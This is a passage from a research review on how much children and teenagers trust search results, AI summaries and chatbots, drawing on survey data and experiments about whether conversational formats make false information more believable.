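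Younger adolescents may well defer more. To override a ranking, a reader has to recognise that a lower result is better, and the 11- to 16-year-olds in Brown and Gummerum's study couldn't reliably pick the better of two pages even after reading both. They would have less information to judge from in a two-line search result. The Ofcom answers also suggest that many children misunderstand what a high position means. However, this is an inference from other tasks, and the effect can't be measured until researchers secretly reorder results for a group of 13-year-olds.

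It's also unclear how much harm the habit does. A pupil who can't tell good pages from bad ones would do better following the ranking than choosing at random, as long as higher results are even slightly more accurate. But rankings don't directly measure accuracy. Google's method counts links from other sites, among other things, and Geri Gay, one of the Cornell researchers, pointed out to The Cornell Daily Sun that a popular site isn't necessarily a credible one. The case for deferring to adverts is weaker still, because a company has paid for the position. A child who takes the top four results for the "best" trainers is therefore making a clearer mistake than one who clicks the first ordinary link to find the population of Peru.

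## How much young people say they trust chatbots and search, and how reliable each is

Search pages now often open with an AI summary instead of an advert or an ordinary link. The blog Screenagers points out that Google added these summaries to US search in May 2024 without asking users to opt in. Children who never chose to use AI may therefore still be reading its answers. Whether they trust those answers too much depends on both how much they believe them and how often the answers are right, but surveys of young people cover only belief.

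### How many minors look things up with AI

In March 2026, the American non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 for its report *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of these children, 75% had used AI summaries on search pages and 67% had used chatbots. Use of AI rose with age, most steeply for questions about health.

| | Aged 9–12 | Aged 13–15 | Aged 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
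| Use any kind of AI | 81% | 89% | 92% |
| Have used a chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Use AI for schoolwork (AI users only) | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Use AI for advice on health or their body (AI users only) | 42% | 60% | 75% |

Other Common Sense Media figures are somewhat lower for the youngest group. Chatterjee (2026) reported in October, in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion, and that the share was nearly three-quarters by age 13.

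Many of these children use AI mainly for fun, so the figures overstate how many use it to find things out. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 about this directly in a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2025. Of these teenagers, 57% had used a chatbot to search for information, 48% to research a topic for school, and only about a fifth to get news.

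British estimates of how many young people use AI differ widely. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use it, rising to 66% at ages 16 and 17. Research by the charity Childnet found that 97% of 8- to 17-year-olds use it, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents*.

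Most of this gap probably comes from what the researchers counted as AI. The Childnet research was for Safer Internet Day, and the UK Safer Internet Centre's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Exec summary* (2026) includes voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri among AI tools. By that definition, the 88% of eight-year-olds who had used a voice assistant count as AI users, even if they only asked it to play a song.

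### Whether chatbots replace search

So far, most teenagers seem to use chatbots in addition to search engines. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 1,017 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 said what they usually did first when stuck on schoolwork. 10% opened an AI app or tool, and 22% searched the internet. Nearly two-thirds asked someone for help or tried to work the problem out themselves.

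But just over half of those who searched said an AI summary was available. A pupil who types a question into Google and reads only the summary has used a search engine, but she has read an answer written by AI. Researchers who count her as a search user will underestimate how much AI has changed the way she looks things up.

Some young people have switched to AI for particular kinds of question. Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives*, which follows the same British children from year to year, describes how Arjun, aged 14, went to ChatGPT for detailed answers about niche topics because it did the searching for him. Angus, aged 13, liked Google's AI summary because it saved him from "scouring the internet for different comparisons" (both names are pseudonyms). The year before, only some of the children had mentioned AI.

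News habits seem to vary by country, though the difference may come from the surveys. Young Australians get news from AI as often as from news websites, according to Western Sydney University's *Young Australians are getting news from AI as often as news websites* (2026). The American Press Institute reports that two-thirds of teenagers and adults in the United States never use AI for news and information. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because teenagers who rarely visit news websites could use AI for news just as rarely.

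### What teenagers say about trusting AI

In an Ofcom survey of AI users aged 13 to 17, 40% said they would trust a news article written by AI as much as or more than one written by a human, and 43% said they would trust it less.

Ofcom presents the 40% as a sign that few children question AI's accuracy. That's a fair worry, but the survey question can't establish it, because a teenager who trusts neither kind of article would also say he trusts them equally. The question is also about an article he knows AI wrote, rather than a chatbot's answer to something he asked. He might distrust the article because he suspects someone is using AI to mass-produce cheap news, and still believe ChatGPT about photosynthesis.

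American teenagers and adults appear more sceptical of AI as a news source. Chatbots were the least trusted source in the Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026), a February survey that included 1,009 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and 1,092 adults. One person in ten considered chatbots more trustworthy than other news sources. This figure combines the two age groups, so trust among teenagers alone may be higher or lower. The American Press Institute, one of the survey's partners, adds that some people may distrust AI for news because they have hardly used it.

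Trust also depends on the task. McClain and colleagues asked teenagers to compare AI with professionals. About a third thought AI would be better at teaching a skill, and about a quarter thought it would be worse. For medical diagnosis, more expected AI to do worse than expected it to do better, and a quarter weren't sure.

It's hard to say whether teenagers trust search more than chatbots, because researchers have seldom asked the same question about both. In Ofcom's 2025 survey, 73% of recent search users aged 13 to 17 said they always or mostly trusted what they found, while 39.4% of the younger Bradford pupils said they didn't trust AI answers at all. The large apparent gap in favour of search may partly reflect who was asked, since the Bradford question also went to pupils who had never used AI, while Ofcom's went only to people who had used a search engine.

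Surveys of what children know about AI are also hard to interpret. Common Sense Media asked whether AI can tell true statements from false ones. Only 35% gave the answer marked correct, that it can't, and just 10% were sure of it. Some of the other 65% said they didn't know, and others may have meant only that chatbots usually get things right. A program that answers most factual questions correctly does separate true from false in a practical sense, so the question isn't a good test of whether children expect AI to make mistakes.

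Ofcom asked teenagers about their ability to recognise AI-generated content and also tested it. About half (52%) said they were confident they could recognise it, but a quarter of these failed to identify an AI-generated image. Roughly 13% of all the teenagers were therefore confident and wrong, far fewer than the 57% who were confident and wrong about search adverts in the earlier survey. However, one image is a limited test, and spotting a fake picture is a different skill from spotting a false sentence, which has no visual flaws to look for.

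### Seventeen British children

*Children's Media Lives* offers possible explanations for the survey answers. Researchers interviewed 17 children aged 9 to 18 between November 2025 and March 2026. The first interviews took place at home and typically lasted two to four hours. Fifteen then kept a media diary for two weeks and had a second interview, and those with smartphones recorded short clips of their screens.

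The clips are little use for studying trust in chatbots, because the children chose what to record and showed themselves scrolling through social media. The evidence on how they treated AI answers comes from what they told the researchers.

Most of the children accepted AI answers without checking the sources, usually because the answer seemed relevant to the question. A chatbot's false answers are usually relevant too, so relevance can't help anyone tell true answers from false ones. Ofcom adds that the children generally treated ordinary search results the same way, so chatbots hadn't introduced the lack of checking, at least among these children.

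Angus, who had thought about this more than most, trusted Google's AI summary because Google is a "multibillion-dollar company" and wouldn't put that at risk. A company that sells information does have reason to keep it accurate, but its product can make money while being wrong some of the time, and the company's size doesn't show whether a particular summary is right. Angus judged news accounts on social media similarly, partly by how many followers they had.

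Few of the children could explain how AI works. Bailey, aged 11, said that Google helps you but "ChatGPT is more intelligent", and he wasn't sure how it worked when the researcher asked. Most of the children treated ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Snapchat's My AI as more or less interchangeable. Some tools look things up and others may not, so children who don't distinguish between them can't adjust their trust to each one.

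Some of the children were less accepting. Caleb, 9, had learned from a teacher that AI makes mistakes. Several older children looked for glitches in social media videos, and Taylor, 17, read the comments to check whether a post was real. The children were generally more suspicious of AI-made videos, which they came across by accident, than of answers they had asked for.

A sample of seventeen children is too small to show how common any of this is. All of them had taken part in earlier years of the study, so they had more practice than most children at talking about their media habits.

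### Google's more reassuring figures

Google's research gives a much more favourable picture. Its *Read The Future Report, our research elevating teen voices across the UK* reports that 76% of UK teenagers regularly consider whether information is trustworthy. Google and the youth consultancy Livity surveyed more than 6,000 teenagers. Rojas instead reports that 77% "always or often" stop to consider whether what they find online can be trusted.

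Google has an interest in this result because it runs the search engine, the AI summaries and one of the main chatbots, and evidence that teenagers are thoughtful users weakens the case for restricting any of them. The number could still be accurate. The sample is large, and Ofcom's figures also rely on what children say about themselves.

The more serious problem is that people can think about whether to trust a source without checking it. Angus considered whether to trust Google's summary and decided he could because Google is rich. He could have told Google's researchers that he often thinks about trustworthiness, and Ofcom's researchers could have recorded that he didn't check, and both would be true.

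The Google question also covers everything teenagers find online. A teenager who doubts half the videos on TikTok but never doubts ChatGPT could truthfully answer "often". The children in Ofcom's study show that this combination is realistic.

Some teenagers may also have given the answer that sounded responsible, as Hargittai and colleagues' Chicago students seem to have done when they overstated how often they checked authors. The Bradford pupils who said they never verified AI answers had less reason to exaggerate, because that answer is less flattering. The two surveys don't contradict each other, though, because a pupil can often wonder about what she reads online and still never verify a chatbot's answers.

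### Trust that survives bad answers

The Shanghai pupils in Qiu and colleagues' study could choose from chatbots such as DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Doubao. The researchers discarded questionnaires from pupils who had never used a chatbot or failed an attention check, which left 152 pupils with a mean age of about 16.

The teenagers in Qiu and colleagues' study were neutral on average, scoring 36.2 on a trust questionnaire with a range of 12 to 60 and a midpoint of 36. The researchers nevertheless describe the teenagers' trust as relatively high, based largely on interviews with 15 of them, aged 16 to 19, who were picked partly because they had a lot of experience with chatbots.

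Boys scored higher than girls (39.1 compared with 34.5), which matches the pattern in Bradford. Pupils who rated their knowledge of AI highly were not detectably more or less trusting. When interviewers asked how chatbots work, most of the pupils who had claimed to understand them could say only that chatbots chat or answer questions, so the ratings may not have measured knowledge well.

Of the 15 interviewees, 14 had received unsatisfactory answers from a chatbot, including invented facts and faulty logic. Most kept using the chatbot. Many blamed how they had worded the question, and one said that after repeated wrong answers she would open a new chat and rephrase. Suzy, one of the British children, also kept using AI for other homework after finding an AI-written essay "so bad" that she rewrote it herself.

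Continuing to use a chatbot after it makes a mistake isn't necessarily a failure of calibration. A pupil who has received fifty good explanations and one invented reference should become warier of the chatbot's references but keep using its explanations. Some of the interviewees did roughly this, by asking fewer questions of the kind that had gone wrong. Blaming the question is a worse habit, because then no error counts against the chatbot.

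### How often the answers are right

None of these surveys scored the answers young people received, so they can't show whether their trust was too high. That trust also can't be compared with a single error rate, because the three formats produce different kinds of errors.

A chatbot's error rate is the share of its answers that contain something false. An AI summary can also go wrong by misreporting a correct page. A list of links doesn't give an answer, so its error rate is how often the page the pupil opens is wrong. That depends on the pupil as well as the search engine, so a professional fact-checker and a 13-year-old could have very different error rates with the same ten links.

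This can make a chatbot the safer choice for a weak reader. A pupil who can't tell an accurate page from a faulty one, like the younger adolescents in Brown and Gummerum's experiment, would pick the accurate one only about half the time. A chatbot that was right clearly more often than that would serve the pupil better. In practice, search results are rarely half wrong, so the chatbot's advantage would usually be smaller and could disappear.

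Reliability depends at least as much on the kind of question as on the format. One of Qiu and colleagues' Shanghai interviewees received fictional references when she asked for help with an essay. Another said that answers to his questions about less familiar topics in Chinese literature, history and philosophy were often distorted or made up. These accounts show where the interviewees noticed errors, but not how common the errors were. A pupil who knows little about a subject will also miss some of them.

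Chatbots have also improved since many of the experiments on trust. Choi and colleagues interviewed students in spring 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release. Yazan and colleagues found that by 2026, current models could answer most of a question set that earlier models had done badly on. Web search has helped chatbots answer questions about recent events, which their training data doesn't cover. A pupil who learned in 2023 that chatbots make up a lot of facts, and still believes it, may now be rejecting many right answers.

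### When high trust makes sense

One of the Shanghai pupils, a 16-year-old, described being unsure about a multiple-choice question, choosing B and then learning that the chatbot's answer was D. "I'll definitely believe it," she said. This may be quite sensible, even though it sounds like over-reliance.

Suppose that on questions like this she is right 40% of the time, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 questions, only the chatbot will be right on 54 (0.9 × 0.6) and only she will be right on 4 (0.4 × 0.1), so when they disagree, she should nearly always switch to the chatbot's answer.

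Suppose the subject is obscure and the chatbot is also right only 40% of the time. On 24 questions out of 100, she will be right and the chatbot wrong, and on another 24 the chatbot will be right and she will be wrong, so switching gains her nothing. Both sets of numbers are invented, but they show why the same habit can be good in one subject and useless in another. To know whether switching will help, she needs some idea of how good the chatbot is at this kind of question, which she can't judge from her own uncertainty.

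The evidence suggests that high trust is now reasonable for well-documented facts and ordinary school explanations. For example, Arjun's teachers let his class use ChatGPT to find definitions for English. Thousands of sources define a common word, and a mistake does little harm. Trust should be lower for obscure subjects, and for recent news if the chatbot hasn't searched the web. A reference needs checking however reliable the chatbot has been, because looking it up takes a minute and an invented one can spoil an essay.

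Chatbots' reliability is harder to judge on health questions, because a chatbot may answer most of them well and a single mistake can still do serious harm. One of the older participants in Ofcom's study noticed blood in their urine and asked ChatGPT about it because they were too embarrassed to raise it with anyone. ChatGPT suggested kidney stones, among other possible causes, and advised seeing a doctor if the colour hadn't changed in 24 to 48 hours. The participant found this "really helpful", and it may have been. But ChatGPT couldn't examine them or run tests, and the participant had no way to judge whether waiting was safe.

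Common Sense Media found that 73% of 9- to 17-year-olds say they would take a question about their health or body to an adult first, while 12% would ask a chatbot first. Among those who use AI every day, 27% would ask a chatbot first.

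## Whether a conversational answer makes false information more believable

Some researchers fear that people trust chatbots too readily because a conversational answer can be convincing whether or not it's true. Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. People judge credibility partly by form, meaning how information looks and sounds, as well as by its content.
2. A fluent conversational answer has a more persuasive form than a web page or a list of links.
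3. A single answer hides the sources and disagreements that would make a reader doubt it.
4. People therefore accept a larger share of false answers from a chatbot than from a search.
5. Young people know less about most subjects, so the effect on them is greater.

Steps 2 and 3 are separate reasons for believing step 4, so if one fails, the other still supports it. Step 4 is about the share of false claims that people accept, not the number they end up believing. Suppose a pupil would accept 40% of the false claims she met on web pages and 60% of those she met in a chatbot's answers. If 10% of the claims on the pages were false but only 5% of the chatbot's were, then out of 100 claims from each source she would believe four false ones from the pages and three from the chatbot, even though she was worse at rejecting the chatbot's false claims.

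Good evidence already supports step 1. In Einav and colleagues' experiment, for example, children reliably avoided a faulty page only when it had typing errors.

In an interview with Penn State, the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar said that ChatGPT seems authoritative partly because its replies are well organised and respond to each user's own question. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that readers can mistake coherence, specific detail and a confident tone for good evidence. Both ideas are plausible, but testing them means separating the effect of an answer's form from the effect of its content. Researchers can show the same words in different interfaces, or remove the interfaces and compare the words each tool produces.

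### The same words from ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) gave UK adults short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. Some participants read the answers as Wikipedia entries, some watched recordings of ChatGPT typing out the same words, and others watched videos of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, saying them aloud.

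Half of the answers were accurate, and half contained two to four errors. Some were factual errors, and others were contradictions that a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer included the correct advice to make loud noises when meeting a wolf, but the reason given was to avoid being noticed. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. Discernment here is the difference between their ratings of accurate and faulty answers.

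In the first experiment, in June 2023, 556 participants with an average age of 43 each judged six answers. In the second, that October, 666 participants with an average age of 42 each judged four, and half of them saw versions with the brand names removed. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the format had no real effect.

| Formats compared | Discernment in the first experiment | Discernment in the second experiment |
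|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant and encyclopedia | Worse with the voice assistant (p < .001) | Worse with the voice assistant (p = .008) |
| Chatbot and encyclopedia | No detectable difference (p = .212) | Worse with the chatbot (p = .029) |
| Voice assistant and chatbot | Worse with the voice assistant (p = .02) | No detectable difference (p = .665) |

The evidence that the voice assistant worsens discernment is therefore stronger than the evidence that the chatbot does, since the chatbot's effect was detectable only in the second experiment. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because a small effect can easily show up in one sample and not in another. But a single result at p = .029 is modest support for the claim that chatbots make people worse at noticing errors.

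Anderl and colleagues also dropped two questions before the second experiment because participants had responded to them oddly. One was about the number of bones in the human body, and people using the chatbot and voice formats had rated its faulty answer slightly above the accurate one. Dropping that question should have made the chatbot look better in the second experiment, so the change can't explain why the chatbot did worse.

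Brand names made no detectable difference, so people weren't simply reacting to ChatGPT's reputation. Participants in both experiments rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy kind of source in general, yet this did not protect them from a chatbot's errors. The Bradford pupils who said they didn't trust AI answers at all may therefore still be misled by them, although Anderl and colleagues tested only adults.

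Anderl and colleagues left out 94 people who admitted looking up the facts during the experiments, so the results show what people believe when they don't check. Participants also watched somebody else's question being answered instead of asking their own. The researchers expect the effect to be stronger in a real conversation, but they didn't test this.

### Social presence and fluency

After rating the answers, participants said how easy the information was to understand (processing fluency) and how much they felt they were interacting with an intelligent being (social presence). The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

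| | Chatbot | Encyclopedia | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency, first experiment | 5.95 | 5.97 | 5.61 |
| Processing fluency, second experiment | 5.77 | 5.90 | 5.45 |
| Social presence, first experiment | 3.72 | 2.49 | 3.41 |
| Social presence, second experiment | 3.53 | 2.56 | 3.26 |

Fluency can't explain the loss of discernment in these experiments. The chatbot and the encyclopedia were almost equally fluent, and people found the voice assistant the hardest to follow even though it reduced their discernment the most. Social presence fits the results better, because it was about a point higher for the chatbot than for the encyclopedia in both experiments.

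However, fluency was bound to be similar because the words were identical, and only the layout and the typing animation could have made one version easier to read. Anderl and colleagues had also written the answers themselves by shortening Wikipedia articles and other reliable texts, so participants didn't read text written by a chatbot. The results therefore can't show whether ChatGPT's usual answers are easier to read than the web pages a pupil would find through Google, some of which are long, technical or badly written.

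Social presence could make people less watchful because, when talking to each other, they normally assume that the other person is trying to tell the truth. Anderl and colleagues suggest that a machine that answers questions in turn may trigger the same assumption.

Their data are consistent with this but don't prove it. Participants who felt more social presence found the answers more credible, but the researchers hadn't varied social presence separately from the format, so someone who found the answers convincing might have decided afterwards that they seemed to come from an intelligent being. Most of the difference in credibility between the conversational formats and the encyclopedia also remained after the researchers accounted for presence, fluency and enjoyment.

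Two experiments that varied how human an AI seemed give less support to social presence as an explanation. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 868 German adults asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces in August 2025. Half talked to "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm manner, and half to "InfoBot", which had a chip icon and a concise, factual style. Participants felt more social presence with Kai but didn't find it detectably more trustworthy or credible. People who felt more presence tended to trust the chatbot more, but other features of the human-like version seem to have cancelled this out.

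*High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (Huo, Li and Lin, 2026) reports a similar result from 536 Chinese adults who watched an AI presenter talk about sleep. A more human-like presenter increased social presence but did not directly increase trust in the information.

Neither result rules out social presence as the cause of what Anderl and colleagues found. InfoBot was also a chatbot that replied to messages, so the comparison was between two conversations, not between a conversation and an encyclopedia page. Neither experiment compared true information with deliberately false information, and social presence might matter mainly when the information contains an error that people could overlook.

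### False health claims in three formats

For *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) tested 405 adults in Poland aged 19 to 71, with an average age of 29. Most of the people they recruited were students, and 80% of the final sample were women.

Each participant read four short texts presented as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts. Two were true according to a fact-checking service. One of these said that soaking the feet in warm water can help with a fever, and the other said that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections. Of the remaining two, one promoted urine therapy and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible).

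| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

(The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding.)

The chatbot format cut discernment roughly in half compared with the article because people found the false texts more credible, while ratings of the true texts hardly changed. It seems more likely that the article format helped people notice that something was wrong, or that the conversational formats made them less likely to notice, than that the chat format made everything seem more authoritative. That effect should have raised ratings of the true texts too, which had room to rise because they averaged near the middle of the scale.

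The chatbot format made false claims more believable, but the average rating of the false texts in that format was still below the midpoint of 3, so people on the whole leaned towards disbelief.

People found false claims more credible in a forum post than in a ChatGPT conversation, so the problem isn't limited to AI. Forum posts and chatbot replies both look like somebody answering a question, which may make people less skeptical. Consistent with this, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found no significant difference in how much people trusted human and artificial partners.

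But the forum posts had advantages unrelated to conversation. They displayed voting buttons and a username that hinted at health expertise, so some readers may have thought they were hearing from a doctor. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, while the chatbot had no pictures. The experiment also had no plain-text version, so it can't show whether the conversational formats made false claims more believable or the article made them less believable.

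There were only two false texts, so the size of the effect could also depend on their topics. One of the "true" texts, about foot baths, was a weak test of judgement. The evidence for foot baths is limited, so a reader who doubted the text wasn't clearly mistaken.

Experience with chatbots didn't seem to help. Among the 146 people who saw the ChatGPT format, those who used chatbots more often rated the false texts about the same as the others did. This makes it less likely that the effect comes only from novelty and will disappear as people get used to chatbots, though frequent users may also differ in other ways.

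### When the interface made no difference

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, found no effect of the interface. In July 2023, they showed 606 English speakers four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Each person saw all four in the same format, either in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or as plain text. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in every interface, and ratings for competence, clarity and engagement didn't differ detectably either. Participants reported ages from 14 to 95, averaging 38, but the paper gives no separate results for minors.

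Anderl and colleagues think the interface made no difference because they showed still images of ChatGPT, which felt less like a conversation than their recordings of it typing. The later Polish experiment also used still images but found a clear effect, which makes this explanation less convincing.

A better explanation is that Huschens and colleagues used only texts without major mistakes. The Polish participants also rated true texts much the same in all three formats, and their ratings differed by format only for false texts. If format mainly affects whether people notice errors, an experiment using texts without major errors won't detect that effect. The study is good evidence that a chat window doesn't make accurate information more credible, but it didn't test whether the format affects how well people tell true information from false.

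People may even trust identical text less when it is labeled as AI-written, the opposite of what we would expect from step 2. In health research that Dolan (2026) describes in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, people found advice from nurses more credible than advice from AI, although the advice itself often mattered more than who gave it. But participants in *Man vs. machine*, an experiment across eleven countries, didn't distrust text about research when they knew AI had written it.

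A label tells readers the source of an answer, whereas step 2 is about the answer's form, and the two can have opposite effects on trust. A pupil may be wary of AI when she sees the label and still find the paragraph under it convincing.

### Clearer prose and longer answers

Huschens and colleagues also varied the source of the text, which Anderl and colleagues had held constant. Each person read two texts from Wikipedia and two of about the same length written by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Participants rated ChatGPT's texts as clearer (a median of 4.50 compared with 4.33) and slightly more engaging. They also took about 5% less time per word to read them, without making more mistakes on comprehension questions.

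This is direct evidence that a chatbot's prose can be easier to read than an encyclopedia's. But readers found the two kinds of text equally trustworthy and competent, even though the chatbot's was clearer. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT for a dictionary article, which is more formal than its usual replies.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) gives more reason to think that AI can make writing sound authoritative. After a text about artificial sweeteners had passed through AI about a hundred times, readers rated it between half a point and a full point more credible on a seven-point scale. Ratings rose whether the original was cautious or assertive, so readers of the AI versions of the cautious text had more confidence in the claims than the original warranted. However, readers didn't become more willing to use sweeteners, and a pupil's chatbot answer hasn't normally been rewritten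 a hundred times.

Length and detail may matter as much as clarity. In *The paradox of information abundance*, Constable, Rajsic and colleagues (2025) had people type 20 questions into a search box and read answers from either ChatGPT or Google's featured snippets (short passages taken from web pages). The researchers hid which tool had produced each answer. For how-to questions, such as how to stand on a surfboard, people found ChatGPT's more detailed answers more trustworthy and informative. But in a surprise multiple-choice test afterwards, they recognised more from Google's shorter answers.

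People may have been right to trust the longer answers more. Somebody learning to stand on a surfboard needs several steps, and an answer that leaves some out is worse. The memory test is more worrying because it suggests that people can be impressed by an explanation without taking in much of it. A pupil revising for an exam could easily mistake being impressed by an explanation for having learned it.

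*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also attributes AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to how much information it can produce quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages, experts who had practised against it could match it. The arguments were about issues, where having more points to make helps, so the result may not apply to a factual question with one right answer.

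It's less clear that ease of reading makes people worse at spotting falsehoods. People asked how many animals Moses took on the ark are more likely to notice that it should be Noah if the question is in a font that's hard to read. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (Fort and Shulman, 2024) describes this finding, but its own experiment with 1,019 people suggests the opposite. Participants did an easy or a difficult task, such as naming two or eight technology leaders, before judging whether information was true. People who found the first task easier tended to feel more confident about understanding current events, and more confident people were better at telling true from false.

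The ease in that experiment came from an earlier task, while a chatbot's fluency is part of the answer itself. Even if an easy task helps people with whatever they read next, smooth wording may make a mistake in the same sentence harder to notice. Still, fluency doesn't automatically make careful readers careless.

### Whether real conversation adds to the effect

Participants in the Polish experiment and in those by Anderl and colleagues saw conversations but didn't take part in them. Studies of persuasion that compared real conversations with single messages have had mixed results.

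In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults either discussed a political issue with an AI model or read a 200-word message written by the same model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. But the conversations took nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so people who had a conversation also saw more arguments.

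*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which both a chatbot and a single AI-written message made people more willing to have a screening test. The trial detected no difference between the two, even though participants spent far longer with the chatbot. The trial did not measure whether people could tell true claims from false ones. Talking to an AI can change people's minds, but it's uncertain how much of the change comes from the conversation and how much from the extra information.

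### What makes the chat format persuasive

Social presence is the best available explanation for why the same false text is more believable when it comes from a chatbot. The chatbot and the encyclopedia differed clearly in social presence but not in fluency. Social presence would also explain the result for forum posts, which appear to come from a person. The evidence is still circumstantial, because the Polish researchers didn't measure social presence and making a chatbot more human-like hasn't directly raised trust. Fluency and detail probably matter more in everyday use, when chatbots write their own answers, but the evidence for them comes mostly from ratings of clarity and trust and doesn't show that they make errors harder to spot.

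How far step 2 holds depends on what the chatbot replaces. People seem to be worse at telling true information from false in a chat format than in an encyclopedia entry or an article, but no worse than in a forum post, and a search for a health question can easily lead to a forum. None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a list of links from which readers chose a page to read.

Applying any of this to adolescents is guesswork, and step 5 may not follow even if the other steps are right. A chatbot can do little to worsen the judgement of readers who can already barely tell an accurate web page from a faulty one, like the younger adolescents in Brown and Gummerum's experiment. A conversational answer might therefore impair the judgement of a well-informed 17-year-old more than that of a 12-year-old, who would have missed the error anyway.

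## Whether getting one answer reduces comparison and checking

Anyone who opens several search results can see whether they agree. A chatbot or an AI summary gives a single answer, and some students prefer it for that reason. Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring undercurrents of learning tensions in an LLM-enhanced landscape*, asked 20 US university students aged 18 to 26 to learn about one topic with Google and another with ChatGPT. "Just tell me one thing, right?" said one student, who was frustrated that Google had led to three websites with different explanations of how the internet works.

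A beginner may reasonably want a single answer, but a reader who sees only one account can't notice when another contradicts it, so she may check less and accept more wrong answers. There is fairly good evidence that people check less when they get a single answer. The evidence that they accept more errors is weaker, mainly because experiments have seldom shown chatbot users and search users the same errors.

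### What people click when the answer comes first

Google showed answers above its links in featured snippets long before it used AI to write the answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that features like these can reduce clicks on links and influence how credible people judge information to be.

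In a study of AI summaries, the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages, and worked out what each person did next. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

| What the person did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
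| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

(In the remaining cases, people searched again or went to a site that wasn't in the results.)

People clicked a result about half as often when Google showed an AI summary, and they almost never opened the sources the summary cited. This may have as much to do with the questions as with the summaries. Google shows summaries more often for long searches and for those phrased as questions, and some questions, such as how long to boil an egg, may need only a one-line answer. The researchers still found fewer clicks after controlling for the length and wording of each search, but they couldn't control for how simple the question was. They also collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some pages may have changed.

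Someone who leaves a search without clicking isn't necessarily being careless. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) points out that neither a click nor its absence always means that a search succeeded. Chapekis and colleagues also counted a session as over when someone left the browser for as little as five seconds, so glancing at a message could end a session.

Chatbot users seem to follow links even less often. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found from US desktop browsing records that people went on to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. A ChatGPT session can include many questions, so the gap per question may be larger. But people also use ChatGPT to write emails or fix code, and those sessions may give them nothing to click.

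Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, asked 27 people aged 19 to 80 to think aloud while they searched for health information in 2024. Participants frequently skipped Google's AI summary and went to the ordinary results. But they were probably more careful than usual, because AI summaries were new and an interviewer was asking whether they trusted what they saw. They also often used ChatGPT despite their doubts about its sources.

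### Effects on trust

People can check answers less without trusting them more, so researchers have to measure checking and trust separately. In *Trusting the Search*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked 21 people, 15 of them aged 18 to 24, to look up answers to six health questions, three with Google and three with ChatGPT. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 and couldn't search the web. After each question, participants rated how much they trusted the information they had found.

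Participants' trust averaged 4.05 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 3.77 for Google. The researchers planted no errors and didn't score the answers, so the extra trust in ChatGPT may have been justified. Irritation with Google may also explain some of the gap, since ten participants complained in interviews about its commercial content. Participants were no more inclined to use ChatGPT than Google for future health questions (3.52 compared with 3.57).

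Two other experiments summarised by Yazan and colleagues are more worrying. In one, by Xu and colleagues, people reported more trust when they used ChatGPT than when they used Google, even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. In the other, by Mayerhofer and colleagues, people who relied mainly on a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several considered it more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

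### Effects on effort and learning

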